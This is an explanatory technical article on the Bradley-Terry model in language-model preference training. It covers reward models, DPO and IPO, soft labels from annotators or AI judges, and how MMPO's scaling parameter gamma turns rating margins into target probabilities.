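# Bradley-Terry target probabilities in preference fine-tuning and the choice of their scaling parameter

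## The Bradley-Terry model and its use in preference training

In preference fine-tuning, a stage of language model training, a developer shows people or another AI system two responses to the same prompt, records which one they judge better, and adjusts the model to make responses like that one more likely. Many methods for doing this are based on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons that converts the difference in quality between two items into the probability that one will be judged better than the other. A scaling parameter, gamma, controls how steeply that probability rises with the difference. The developer has to choose gamma when the quality scores come from a rating scale.

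An annotator compares two responses to the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" Both are correct, but response A is short and response B is full of jargon. The annotator picks A. The record of that choice, with the prompt, A as winner and B as loser, is a preference label. It doesn't include how much better A seemed or whether a second annotator would have agreed. The Bradley-Terry model represents this missing information by treating the choice as a random draw in which A had some probability of winning.

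### Strengths, odds and log-odds

The model gives each item a positive number, its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A preferred to B) = a / (a + b).

With strengths of 3 and 1, A wins with probability 3/4, or 75%. The odds are 3 to 1, the ratio of the strengths, so strengths of 30 and 10 would give the same probability.

People who train language models usually write the same formula in terms of rewards, which can be any real number, positive or negative. The reward r of an item is the natural logarithm of its strength, so a = exp(r_A) and b = exp(r_B). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by a gives

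P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + b/a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B).

The sigmoid is the S-shaped function sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). It equals one half at z = 0, approaches 1 as z grows and approaches 0 as z falls. In the example, the rewards are ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and ln 1 = 0, so the reward gap is about 1.10 and sigmoid(1.10) is 0.75, as before. The inverse of the sigmoid is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so under Bradley-Terry the reward gap equals the log-odds of the preference probability p. For p = 0.75, the log-odds is ln 3.

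The Bradley-Terry model also determines the odds for pairs that nobody has compared. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A beats C at 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%, because odds multiply along a chain of comparisons (equivalently, log-odds add). *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects the known justifications for the formula. One of them, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1955, derives the whole model from this multiplication of odds alone.

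The Bradley-Terry model cannot fit every set of win probabilities. Four items make six pairs, and the six win probabilities could in principle be anything, but the model has only three free parameters to fit them. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) reports that the model usually fitted data from food technology and consumer testing well, and that where it failed, one of the items often had a characteristic that the others lacked.

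The psychologist Louis Thurstone set out the idea of deriving a scale from comparisons in 1927, before the Bradley-Terry formula. His *A Law of Comparative Judgment* starts from the fact that an observer who sees the same pair several times does not always make the same choice, and uses the proportion of choices to measure how far apart the two items lie. Thurstone assumed a bell curve, while Bradley-Terry uses the logistic curve, but the two give very similar results in practice (Bradley cites a comparison on typewriter carbon paper).

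The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the strength formula itself soon afterwards, in a paper that some authors date to 1928 and others to 1929. He wanted to rate chess players in tournaments where not everyone had played everyone else equally often. According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, little work was done in the field for about the next 25 years. Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the formula independently in 1952, with taste tests in mind, and it was named after them.

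### Why the unit of a reward is a choice

Adding 5 to the rewards of both A and B doesn't change the gap between them, so it doesn't change the probability either. Both strengths are multiplied by exp(5), which cancels in the fraction. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) proves in a short lemma. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt therefore determine only the differences between those responses' rewards. If a response to one prompt has a reward of 5 and a response to another has a reward of 2, that is not by itself evidence that the first response is better.

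Multiplying both rewards by the same positive factor preserves their ranking but changes the implied certainty. For example, doubling them turns a gap of 1.10 into 2.20, which raises the odds from 3 to 1 to 9 to 1 and the probability from 75% to 90%.

Chess ratings make this easy to see. The Elo system, which Glickman traces back to Zermelo's model, has in its common modern form the formula

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)),

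if one leaves draws aside. R is a player's rating. By this convention a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, a lead of 200 points gives 76%, and the 3-to-1 favourite from the example above leads by about 191 points. In natural-logarithm units that same lead was 1.10. Nothing about the players differs between the two descriptions. Suppose now that someone kept the ratings but replaced the 400 in the formula with 200: the 191-point favourite would have odds of 9 to 1. A gap in points implies no probability at all until somebody fixes how many points go with which odds.

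### Fitting a reward model

In practice the strengths are unknown and are usually estimated by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values under which the recorded choices were most probable. Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper gives an example with roast pork from hogs on three diets. One judge compared each pair of diets five times, choosing the first diet in only one of its ten comparisons and the other two in seven each. The maximum-likelihood strengths, which Bradley reprints, are 0.053, 0.474 and 0.474. They give the first diet a 10% chance against either rival, so its expected number of wins in ten comparisons is one, which matches the judge's record. In general, the maximum-likelihood strengths in this model are those at which each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

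The Bradley-Terry model can't directly estimate a separate strength for each response from a language model, because preference data contain far too few comparisons per response. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast this use of the formula with a public chatbot leaderboard. The leaderboard ranked 130 models from more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model on average, which is enough to estimate 130 strengths. In preference training data, an annotator typically compares a given response with one other response, once. Even with more data, estimating a separate strength for each response would leave no way to score a new one.

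Developers therefore train a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt x and a response y and outputs one number, the reward r(x, y). It often starts as a copy of the language model with an extra layer on top. Because the network computes the reward from the text, training on one comparison also changes the rewards of similar responses, including ones that no annotator has seen. Training depends on this generalization because the data contain few repeated comparisons of the same response.

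Write y_w for the labelled winner, y_l for the loser, and u for the predicted reward gap, r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l). The network's predicted probability for the label is sigmoid(u). Maximum likelihood asks for the product of these probabilities over all pairs to be as large as possible, which is the same as making the average of

loss = −log sigmoid(u)

as small as possible. If the network gives the labelled winner a 75% chance, the loss on that pair is 0.29. At 50% it is 0.69, and at 25%, where the network has the order wrong, 1.39.

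This loss is a special case of the cross-entropy, the standard loss for training a classifier. For a target probability p and a predicted probability q, the cross-entropy is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q). An ordinary preference label has p = 1, which removes the second term, but a developer can choose a target below 1. Sun and colleagues point out that fitting a Bradley-Terry reward model amounts to training a classifier on pairs.

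### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

A reward model only scores text. To get a language model that writes better text, developers have traditionally added a round of reinforcement learning, in which the language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. Left to itself this process can drift into odd responses that score well only because the reward model never saw anything like them. The usual objective therefore includes a penalty:

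maximise: average reward − lambda × KL(π || π_ref).

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the language model under training gives to response y for prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) is the same quantity for the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two models agree completely and grows as their probabilities become more different. The KL coefficient, lambda, sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the language model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and prevents a collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

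### Direct preference optimization

The full procedure involves several networks and a lot of sampling during training. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, with a loss of the same form as the one above. The derivation takes four steps.

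1. *The optimal policy.* The objective above has an exact solution. For any reward r, the best possible language model is

   π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / lambda) / Z(x),

   where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, note that r equals lambda × log exp(r / lambda). Moving the reward inside the logarithm of the KL term in this way turns the objective for one prompt into −lambda × KL(π || π_opt) + lambda × log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and the first is at its highest, zero, when π equals π_opt.

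2. *The reward, solved from the policy.* Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

   r(x, y) = lambda × log(π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + lambda × log Z(x).

Every reward thus corresponds to a change in probability relative to the reference model, plus a term in Z(x). This term is hard to compute because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write, and even estimating it takes a lot of computation.

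3. *The cancelled constant.* Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it drops out, for exactly the reason that adding 5 to both rewards changed nothing:

   r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = lambda × [log(π_opt(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π_opt(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))].

4. *The loss.* Now put the language model under training, π, in the place of π_opt, and call the bracket Delta, the log-ratio gap:

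   Delta = log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)).

The predicted reward gap is u = beta × Delta, where beta is the DPO coefficient, and the loss on the pair is −log sigmoid(beta × Delta).

Delta measures how much more training has raised the winner's log-probability than the loser's. It can therefore grow even while the winner becomes less probable, as long as the loser's probability falls by a larger factor.

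We can check this with the earlier numbers. Suppose the true reward gap is 1.10, the reference model assigns both responses the same probability, and lambda and beta are both 0.5. By step 1, the optimal model makes the winner exp(1.10 / 0.5) = 9 times as probable as the loser. Delta is then ln 9 = 2.20, and u is 0.5 × 2.20 = 1.10. Sigmoid(1.10) is 75%, which matches the 75% given at the start.

Rafailov and colleagues write beta for both coefficients because the two are the same number in their derivation. Separate letters are still useful because lambda weights a penalty that a reinforcement-learning algorithm computes, while DPO training computes no such penalty and uses beta only to turn Delta into a reward gap. Their default for beta was 0.1, but they used 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts. DPO training normally begins with the language model identical to its reference, so Delta and u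 are initially zero on every pair and the predicted probability of every label is one half, whatever the value of beta.

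## Turning preference labels into target probabilities

A target probability of exactly 1 is a hard label, and a target strictly between 0 and 1 is a soft label. The usual loss, −log sigmoid(u), sets the target to 1, so a developer who trains on ordinary preference labels with it uses hard labels, often without noticing. In the example of the two answers about the blue sky, one annotator picked A once, and the model is trained towards a 100% chance that A wins.

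Under Bradley-Terry, no finite reward gap reaches a target of 1, because sigmoid(u) is below 1 for every finite u. A gap of 5 gives a probability of 99.3% and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%, and in both cases a larger gap would lower the loss further. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* that a target of 1 overstates the preference between responses of nearly equal quality. They also argue that it encourages overfitting, in which a model learns accidents of its training data that don't hold for new data. Their method, MMPO, instead uses a target probability computed from quality ratings. A developer can also get a target below 1 from an estimated error rate, the votes of several annotators or the confidence of an AI judge.

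### Why hard labels encourage overfitting

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the KL penalty has no effect on the language model when the reward gap is infinite. Suppose only two responses are possible and the reference model gives each of them 50%. As in the derivation of DPO, the optimal model's odds of the winner over the loser are exp(u / lambda), where u is the reward gap and lambda is the KL coefficient. If the gap is finite, a larger lambda brings these odds closer to 1 to 1, which keeps the model near its reference. If the gap is infinite, the odds are infinite whatever the value of lambda, so the loser's probability is zero.

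The same thing happens when the true preference is far from unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues take a pair in which the true probability of preferring one response is 0.8. The correct reward gap is ln 4, or about 1.39. The optimal model would give the weaker response a probability of 47% with lambda at 10, and 6% with lambda at 0.5. But if the dataset has only one comparison and the favourite won it, the observed share of wins is 1, and the best fit to the data gives the weaker response 0% at either setting. With three independent comparisons, the favourite would win all of them about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%), with the same result. Most pairs in preference data are compared only once, so their observed share is always 0 or 1.

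Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed this in small simulations. One simulation had three possible responses, each pair appeared once in the data, and one response beat both of the others. DPO moved all the probability to that response at every strength of regularisation they tried. When a response never won, DPO also drove its probability to zero. They expect this second problem to be more common in real data, since a language model can write a vast number of responses and few will ever have a recorded win.

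The simulations trained a model with three parameters for 18,000 steps, which is very different from training a language model that sees each pair a few times. The argument shows where the loss is lowest, but not how close a real training run gets to that point, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge that stopping early limits the damage. They also argue that a separate reward model offers some protection, because in practice developers regularise it and its rewards stay finite.

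Their remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO). They first write a general objective, in which the language model maximises the average of some function of the preference probability, minus the KL penalty. Under Bradley-Terry, both DPO and reinforcement learning on a learned reward correspond to using the log-odds as that function. Log-odds have no upper limit, and they make a rise from 99% to about 99.3% worth as much as a rise from 50% to 60%. IPO uses the preference probability itself, which can't exceed 1, so the penalty keeps its force. The loss on a pair becomes

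loss = (Delta − 1 / (2 × lambda))²,

where Delta is the log-ratio gap. With lambda at 0.5, the target for Delta is 1, and in the example with two equally likely responses the winner ends up at 73%.

IPO thus removes the infinite target, but it still sets the same target for every labelled pair because a preference label alone doesn't show how much better the winner was.

### Soft labels and the reward gaps they imply

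Keeping the cross-entropy and lowering the target also makes the best reward gap finite. Since 1 − sigmoid(u) equals sigmoid(−u), the cross-entropy for a target p is

loss = −p log sigmoid(u) − (1 − p) log sigmoid(−u).

For a single pair, this is lowest when the predicted probability equals the target, which means that u equals the log-odds of p. Each target therefore corresponds to one reward gap:

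| Target p | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gap u at the minimum | 0 | 0.41 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 2.94 | 4.60 | infinite |

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the two-sided loss before it was applied to language models, to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long. If they chose one clip, the pair got a hard label. If they called the clips equally good, each clip got a target of one half. If they said they couldn't compare the clips, the researchers dropped the pair. A tie is the simplest soft label, and it trains the reward model to give the two clips equal rewards.

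### Allowing for wrong labels

Some labels are simply mistakes. An annotator may misread the prompt or click the wrong button. If a developer believes that a fraction ε of the labels in a dataset are wrong, a natural target for every pair is 1 − ε. Kim and colleagues credit the use of this idea in DPO to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, who named the method conservative DPO. Its loss is

loss = −(1 − ε) log sigmoid(beta × Delta) − ε log sigmoid(−beta × Delta).

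Label smoothing subtracts a constant, ε, from the target in classifier training. With ε at 0.1, the target is 0.9, and the reward gap that minimizes the loss falls from infinity to 2.20. The developer supplies only an overall error rate, so every pair gets the same target.

Smoothing makes most sense when each pair has one label. If many annotators compare a pair and 80% choose A, their hard labels average 0.8, which already reflects any mistakes they made. Smoothing each label with ε = 0.1 would lower the average target to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, which adjusts for those mistakes a second time.

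Christiano and colleagues handled mistakes differently. They assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, on the grounds that people keep making some errors even when one clip is far better. Half of the random answers go to each clip, so the predicted probability becomes

P(label) = 0.9 × sigmoid(u) + 0.05.

With this allowance, the predicted probability can't rise above 95%. The allowance changes the model's prediction but leaves the label at 1, so it isn't equivalent to a smoothed target of 0.95. On a pair with a hard label, the loss keeps falling towards a floor of about 0.05 as the reward gap grows, so no finite gap minimises it. With a smoothed target of 0.95, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.94. The allowance does limit the loss on a label that contradicts the model to −log 0.05, about 3.0, whereas the ordinary loss on such a label grows without bound as the model becomes more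 confident. Christiano and colleagues used separate regularisation to keep their rewards moderate, adjusting its strength so that the loss on held-out data stayed between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

A constant error rate is a crude assumption, because people are more likely to mislabel close comparisons than easy ones. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) assumes that an annotator first labels a pair according to their true preference, following Bradley-Terry, and that the label may then flip with a probability that depends on the pair. The training loss corrects for that probability. *PLC-DPO* (2026) sorts pairs into clean, flipped and tied ones by comparing the language model being trained with its reference model. *RE-PO* also rejects the assumption that all labels are equally reliable, citing differences in annotators' expertise and effort. Estimating each pair's reliability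 from labels alone is hard, because the model used for the estimate learned from those same labels. More information from the annotators would make this easier.

### Shares of raters

The most direct way to get that information is to ask more people. If ten annotators compare A with B and seven choose A, the developer can use 0.7 as the target. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues likewise define the true preference probability as the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers one response to the other. The share of annotators who choose A measures how much people disagree about that particular pair, which an overall error rate can't do.

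Each extra annotator costs money, and the share of votes from only a few is an imprecise estimate of the true probability. With ten annotators and a true probability of 0.7, the standard error of the share is about 14 percentage points. With three annotators, the vote is often unanimous even when opinion is divided, and the target is then 1 again. A standard correction adds an imaginary vote for each side, which turns three votes out of three into four out of five, a target of 0.8.

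### Probabilities from an AI judge

A language model can act as the annotator and give a probability for each possible answer, which a person's click doesn't provide. *Constitutional AI* (2022) used these probabilities to train an assistant to be harmless. The researchers showed a feedback model a conversation, two possible responses marked (A) and (B), and one of 16 written principles for choosing the less harmful one. They then took the model's probability for each option as its next words and divided it by the sum of the two. For example, if the model gives (A) a probability of 0.6 and (B) 0.2, the target for (A) is 0.75.

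These soft labels led to much better results than rounding each one to 0 or 1. The researchers suspected this was because the feedback model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that they roughly matched how often the model was right. The researchers compared the results qualitatively, based on the trained assistants' responses.

When the researchers asked the feedback model to reason in writing before answering, the reasoning usually ended by naming one option. The model then gave that option a probability close to 100%, so the targets were close to hard 0-or-1 labels. The researchers therefore clamped the targets, replacing any value outside a chosen range with the nearest end of the range. A range of 20% to 80% helped slightly and a range of 40% to 60% helped more, so they used the narrower range for their main results. Without clamping, the assistants learned to give more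 extreme responses.

Most of the raw probabilities were near 0 or 1, so clamping them to the narrower range gave most pairs a target of 0.6 for the favoured response. This is close to label smoothing with ε = 0.4. The clamped targets preserved which response the feedback model preferred, but almost nothing about how its confidence varied between pairs.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, used PaLM 2, a Google language model, to label summaries and dialogue. They prompted it to choose the better of two responses and compared the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". Because the order of the responses affected these probabilities, they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. If a response gets 0.9 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, its target is 0.7. They trained a reward model on these targets with the two-sided cross-entropy, and rounded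 the probabilities only to measure how often PaLM 2's labels matched human labels.

A judge's probability is already between 0 and 1, so a developer can use it directly as a target, though it may not be a good one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the practice as using the AI's probability of preferring a response in place of the human one, and warns that a biased or overconfident judge distorts the training objective. Clamping the probability and averaging it over both response orders can correct some of these faults, but neither shows that 0.7 from the judge means that 70% of people would agree.

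### From a rating difference to a target

Human or AI annotators often rate each response separately on a scale. The difference between two ratings indicates how much better one response is, while a simple choice between the two only indicates which is better. MMPO converts the rating difference into a target probability and trains on it in five steps.

1. *Rate both responses.* Say A gets 8 out of 10 and B gets 6.
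2. *Subtract.* The quality margin is m = 8 − 6 = 2 points.
3. *Multiply by the scaling parameter gamma*, which determines how much certainty a point is worth. With gamma at 0.5, gamma × m is 1.
4. *Apply the sigmoid.* The target is p = sigmoid(gamma × m) = sigmoid(1), or 73%.
5. *Insert p in the two-sided cross-entropy* and train as usual.

The fourth step is the Bradley-Terry formula with gamma × m as the reward gap. For a reward model, the loss on the pair is

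loss = −sigmoid(gamma × m) × log sigmoid(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) − (1 − sigmoid(gamma × m)) × log sigmoid(r(x, y_l) − r(x, y_w)).

For DPO, the reward gap implied by the language model takes the place of the difference between the two rewards:

loss = −sigmoid(gamma × m) × log sigmoid(beta × Delta) − (1 − sigmoid(gamma × m)) × log sigmoid(−beta × Delta).

The ratings and gamma are fixed before training, so p is a constant for each pair and only the reward gap changes. The loss on a pair is lowest when that gap equals gamma × m, which is why the method's name includes "margin matching".

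In the example, the loss is 0.69 when the model predicts 50% for A, reaches its minimum of 0.58 at 73%, and rises to 0.84 at 95%. A confident prediction in the right direction therefore has a higher loss than a prediction of 50%, whereas with a hard label the loss at 95% would be only 0.05. If both responses have the same rating, m is 0 and p is one half, which is also the target Christiano and colleagues used for ties in their experiments.

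Ratings can also enter the loss through the reward gap. According to Kim and colleagues, the developers of Meta's Llama 2 models collected preferences rated for strength on a four-point scale and subtracted an amount based on that strength from the reward gap inside the sigmoid. A stronger preference then requires a larger gap to reach the same loss. The target is still 1, however, so the loss on every pair keeps falling as the gap grows. MMPO changes the target so that the loss on each pair is lowest at a finite gap.

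### UltraFeedback and Stanford Human Preferences

Kim and colleagues tested MMPO on two public datasets whose scores differ in almost every respect.

For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 instructions and had four language models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written description of each score. It also gave each answer an overall rating. Kim and colleagues, who used a cleaned version of the dataset with 60,829 training pairs, describe its ratings as running from 1 to 10. The two answers had equal ratings in about 6% of the pairs, while their ratings differed by more than one point in 58% and by more than two in 35%.

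Subtracting two ratings makes sense only if the judge applied the same standard to both. To reduce inconsistency, Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 score all four answers to an instruction together on each of four qualities. But they asked for the overall ratings one answer at a time. A reward model trained with the overall ratings was less accurate than one trained with the specific scores on one of four test sets of human preferences (62.0% against 65.2%), and was close on the others. Cui and colleagues suggest inconsistent standards as one possible reason. The other possible reason is that four specific scores are more precise than one overall number, and their comparison can't separate the two.

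Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) comes from Reddit, where users vote comments up or down. According to Stanford's dataset card, it contains 385,563 preferences across 18 forums, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. Each example is a post that asks a question, with two comments that answer it. A comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus 1. Early comments get more votes because more people see them, so the compilers chose pairs in which the later comment scored higher and labelled that comment the winner.

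Kim and colleagues report that a quarter of the pairs in SHP have a score difference of 2 or less, another quarter differ by up to 7, and the top quarter differ by 27 to 43,000. They drew about 55,000 examples in equal numbers from the four quarters so that training would include both small and large differences. A gamma of 0.1, chosen here only for illustration, would give a target of 55% at a difference of 2, 67% at 7, 94% at 27, and a target indistinguishable from a hard label at 43,000.

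A Reddit score also depends on how many people read the post. Scores of 4 and 2 give the same margin as scores of 102 and 100, even though the winner's score is double the loser's in the first pair and only 2% higher in the second. The dataset card suggests using the ratio of the scores to identify strong preferences, but Kim and colleagues used the difference when they applied MMPO.

### Why only a rating difference needs a scale

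Some inputs are already probabilities, so training can use them without conversion. If seven out of ten annotators prefer a response, its target probability is 0.7 whatever the scaling parameter. An AI judge's 0.75 is also a probability, as is the error rate ε in label smoothing. A developer who distrusts these numbers may shrink them, as Constitutional AI does by clamping.

A 2-point margin becomes a target probability of 73% with gamma at 0.5, 88% with gamma at 1, and 98% with gamma at 2. The margin alone does not determine which of these to use. The scale of chess ratings is a free choice in the same way. The value of gamma also depends on the units of the ratings. Suppose a developer converts ratings of 8 and 6 from a scale of 1 to 10 to a scale of 1 to 5. They become about 4.1 and 3.2, and the margin shrinks from 2 to 0.89. With gamma still at 0.5, the target would drop from 73% to 61%,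 although the judge's opinion is unchanged. The developer would have to raise gamma to 1.125 to restore the original target.

SHP needs a gamma too, even though its scores come from votes. Kim and colleagues reproduce a pair from a forum on employment questions in which one comment scored 66 and the other 14. Reddit users voted on each comment separately rather than choosing between them, so the scores can't be read as 66 votes against 14, which would make the target 82.5%. Many users may have seen only one of the comments, and the scores are net of downvotes. Users could also see the current scores, and according to the dataset card, a high score attracts further upvotes. The difference of 52 is a margin on a scale specific to Reddit, and converting it into a probability requires choosing gamma.

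## What the scaling parameter controls

Choosing gamma means making an assumption about how noisy people's judgments are. If people nearly always pick the response with the higher score, even when the scores are close, gamma should be large so that a small margin gives a target near 1. It should be small if they often pick the lower-scoring response. The relationship between gamma and noise is exact because the Bradley-Terry formula follows from a simple model of a judge whose impressions vary.

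### Gamma as the inverse of the noise scale

Take responses A and B again, with ratings of 8 and 6. Suppose that each time an annotator compares them, the felt quality of each response is its rating plus a new random disturbance, and she picks the response with the higher felt quality. A usually wins, but B sometimes wins because it seems unusually good or A seems unusually bad. Thurstone reasoned along these lines, and economists call such models random utility models.

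How often B wins depends on how the disturbances are distributed. The Bradley-Terry model follows exactly if the disturbances have a Gumbel distribution, which resembles a bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The chance that a Gumbel disturbance falls below x is exp(−exp(−x/s)), where s is the noise scale in rating points.

1. *Reverse the order.* Replace each felt quality X with exp(−X/s). The response that feels better now has the smaller number.
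2. *Recognise a waiting time.* If X is a rating q plus Gumbel noise of scale s, the chance that exp(−X/s) exceeds t works out at exp(−t × exp(q/s)). This is the exponential distribution, which also describes the wait for a radioactive atom to decay. Its rate here is exp(q/s), so a higher rating means a shorter wait on average.
3. *Compare two waits.* If two independent waits have rates a and b, the one with rate a ends first with probability a / (a + b).

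The last expression is the strength formula of the Bradley-Terry model, with strengths exp(8/s) and exp(6/s). The rewards are therefore 8/s and 6/s, and A wins with probability

p = sigmoid((8 − 6)/s) = sigmoid(m/s).

MMPO sets the target probability that response A beats response B to p = sigmoid(gamma × m), where m is A's score minus B's. Gamma is therefore 1/s, where s is the noise scale. If the noise scale is 2 points, gamma is 0.5, and a response that scores 2 points higher wins 73% of the time.

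*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) proves the same result for a noise scale of 1 in a slightly different way, using the fact that the difference between two independent Gumbel variables of equal scale follows a logistic distribution, whose cumulative curve is the sigmoid. It also derives the probability that one response feels better than the other by at least d. For a general noise scale s, this probability is sigmoid((m − d)/s). With s at 2, A feels at least one point better than B in 62% of comparisons.

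With a noise scale of s, the disturbance to a single response has a standard deviation of about 1.28 × s, and the difference between two disturbances has one of about 1.81 × s. (Amini and colleagues mistakenly give the variance of the difference as 1, which is its scale; the variance is about 3.3.) A gamma of 0.5 describes a judge whose impression of one response varies with a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, which is a lot for ratings from 1 to 10. At a gamma of 4.4, the standard deviation would be only 0.3 points.

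Bradley-Terry's assumption that every response has the same noise scale matters more than its choice of a Gumbel distribution, which gives nearly the same probabilities as Thurstone's bell curve. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) drops that assumption with a reward model that learns a separate distribution over ratings for each response. The probability of a preference is the chance that a rating drawn for the winner exceeds one drawn for the loser. Bradley-Terry is the special case in which all the distributions are Gumbel curves of one fixed shape. The learned distribution can have two peaks for a response that half the annotators love and half dislike. A single gamma can't represent that, because it sets one spread for the whole dataset.

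### The limits at zero and infinity

As the noise scale grows without limit, gamma approaches 0 and the noise outweighs any difference in ratings. Every target approaches one half, even for a response rated 10 against a response rated 1. DPO training starts with a predicted probability of one half on every pair, so at a gamma of 0 the loss would already be at its minimum and training would not change the model.

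As the noise scale shrinks to 0, gamma grows without limit. In this limit, the response with the higher rating always wins, so every pair with a nonzero margin gets a target of 1. MMPO then matches training on ordinary hard labels, provided that the labels agree with the ratings, except for ties, whose target is one half at every finite gamma.

### Odds per rating point

The log-odds of the target are gamma × m, so each extra rating point adds gamma to the log-odds and multiplies the odds by exp(gamma). When gamma is 1.1, a one-point difference gives odds of about 3 to 1 and a two-point difference gives about 9 to 1. When gamma is 2.2, a one-point difference already gives about 9 to 1.

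Kim and colleagues plot the target against the margin for gammas of 0.5, 1.1, 2.2 and 4.4. The formula gives the following targets at three margins:

| Gamma | Odds per point | Margin of 1 | Margin of 3 | Margin of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 to 1 | 62.2% | 81.8% | 98.9% |
| 1.1 | 3 to 1 | 75.0% | 96.4% | 99.995% |
| 2.2 | 9 to 1 | 90.0% | 99.9% | over 99.9999% |
| 4.4 | 81 to 1 | 98.8% | 99.9998% | over 99.9999% |

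Most of the variation is in the column for a margin of 1. At a margin of 9, the largest possible on a scale of 1 to 10, all four values of gamma give a target close to a hard label. A target of 95% requires log-odds of 2.94, which corresponds to a margin of 5.9 points at a gamma of 0.5, 2.7 at 1.1, 1.3 at 2.2 and 0.7 at 4.4.

How much the choice of gamma matters depends on the margins in the data. Of the UltraFeedback pairs that Kim and colleagues used, 58% had ratings more than one point apart. With gamma at 4.4, those pairs would all have targets above 98.8%, so training would differ noticeably from hard-label training only for ties and the closest pairs.

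The figure that opens Kim and colleagues' paper shows much softer targets. The prompt is a request for an acrostic poem on the letters ABC. A poem rated 10 gets a soft label of 0.95 against a poem rated 1, and 0.7 against a plainer poem rated 7. The first target, at a margin of 9, implies a gamma of ln(19)/9, or 0.33. The second, at a margin of 3, implies ln(7/3)/3, or 0.28. No single gamma gives both targets exactly, but 0.3 comes close, with 0.94 and 0.71.

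With a gamma of 0.3, each point of margin multiplies the odds by only 1.35. With 1.1, the figure's two targets would be 99.995% and 96.4%, and on a bar chart they would look almost the same as the hard labels it contrasts them with. The figure is an illustration, and its soft targets aren't necessarily typical of the method. About two thirds of the UltraFeedback pairs have a margin of 2 points or less. A gamma of 0.3 would give all of these pairs targets below 65%, while a gamma of 1.1 gives 90% at a margin of 2.

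### Why gamma has a unit

The noise scale is measured in rating points, so gamma is measured per rating point. The product gamma × m has no unit, so it can go into the sigmoid. Converting ratings to another scale therefore changes the gamma they need.

In the Stanford Human Preferences data (SHP), a point is one net vote on Reddit. A gamma of 0.3 per vote gives these targets at the margins that divide the dataset into quarters:

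| Margin in votes | 2 | 7 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target at 0.3 per vote | 65% | 89% | 99.97% |

With a gamma of 0.3, the top quarter of SHP pairs, which have margins of 27 votes or more, would have effectively hard labels. The median SHP margin of about 7 votes gives a target of 89%, while the median UltraFeedback margin of between 1 and 2 points gives a target between 57% and 65%. A developer would have to cut gamma to 0.1 per vote in SHP to give a 27-vote lead the same target that a 9-point lead has in UltraFeedback at 0.3.

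Gammas from different datasets are therefore not directly comparable. Multiplying each gamma by its dataset's median margin gives a fairer comparison, because the product is the log-odds of a typical pair. In the example above, the product is 2.1 for SHP and between 0.3 and 0.6 for UltraFeedback.

Even when ratings share a unit, the gap between 9 and 10 may not reflect the same difference in quality as the gap between 4 and 5, and GPT-4 may spread its ratings more widely than a human would. A given gamma still assigns the same preference odds to a one-point gap anywhere on the scale.

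### A noise scale is not an error rate

A small gamma and a constant error rate both lower the target below 1, but they differ at large margins. With any positive gamma, the target approaches 1 as the margin grows, because no ordinary disturbance makes a terrible response seem better than an excellent one. A constant error rate ε caps the target at 1 − ε, because careless mistakes are as likely on an obvious pair as on a close one.

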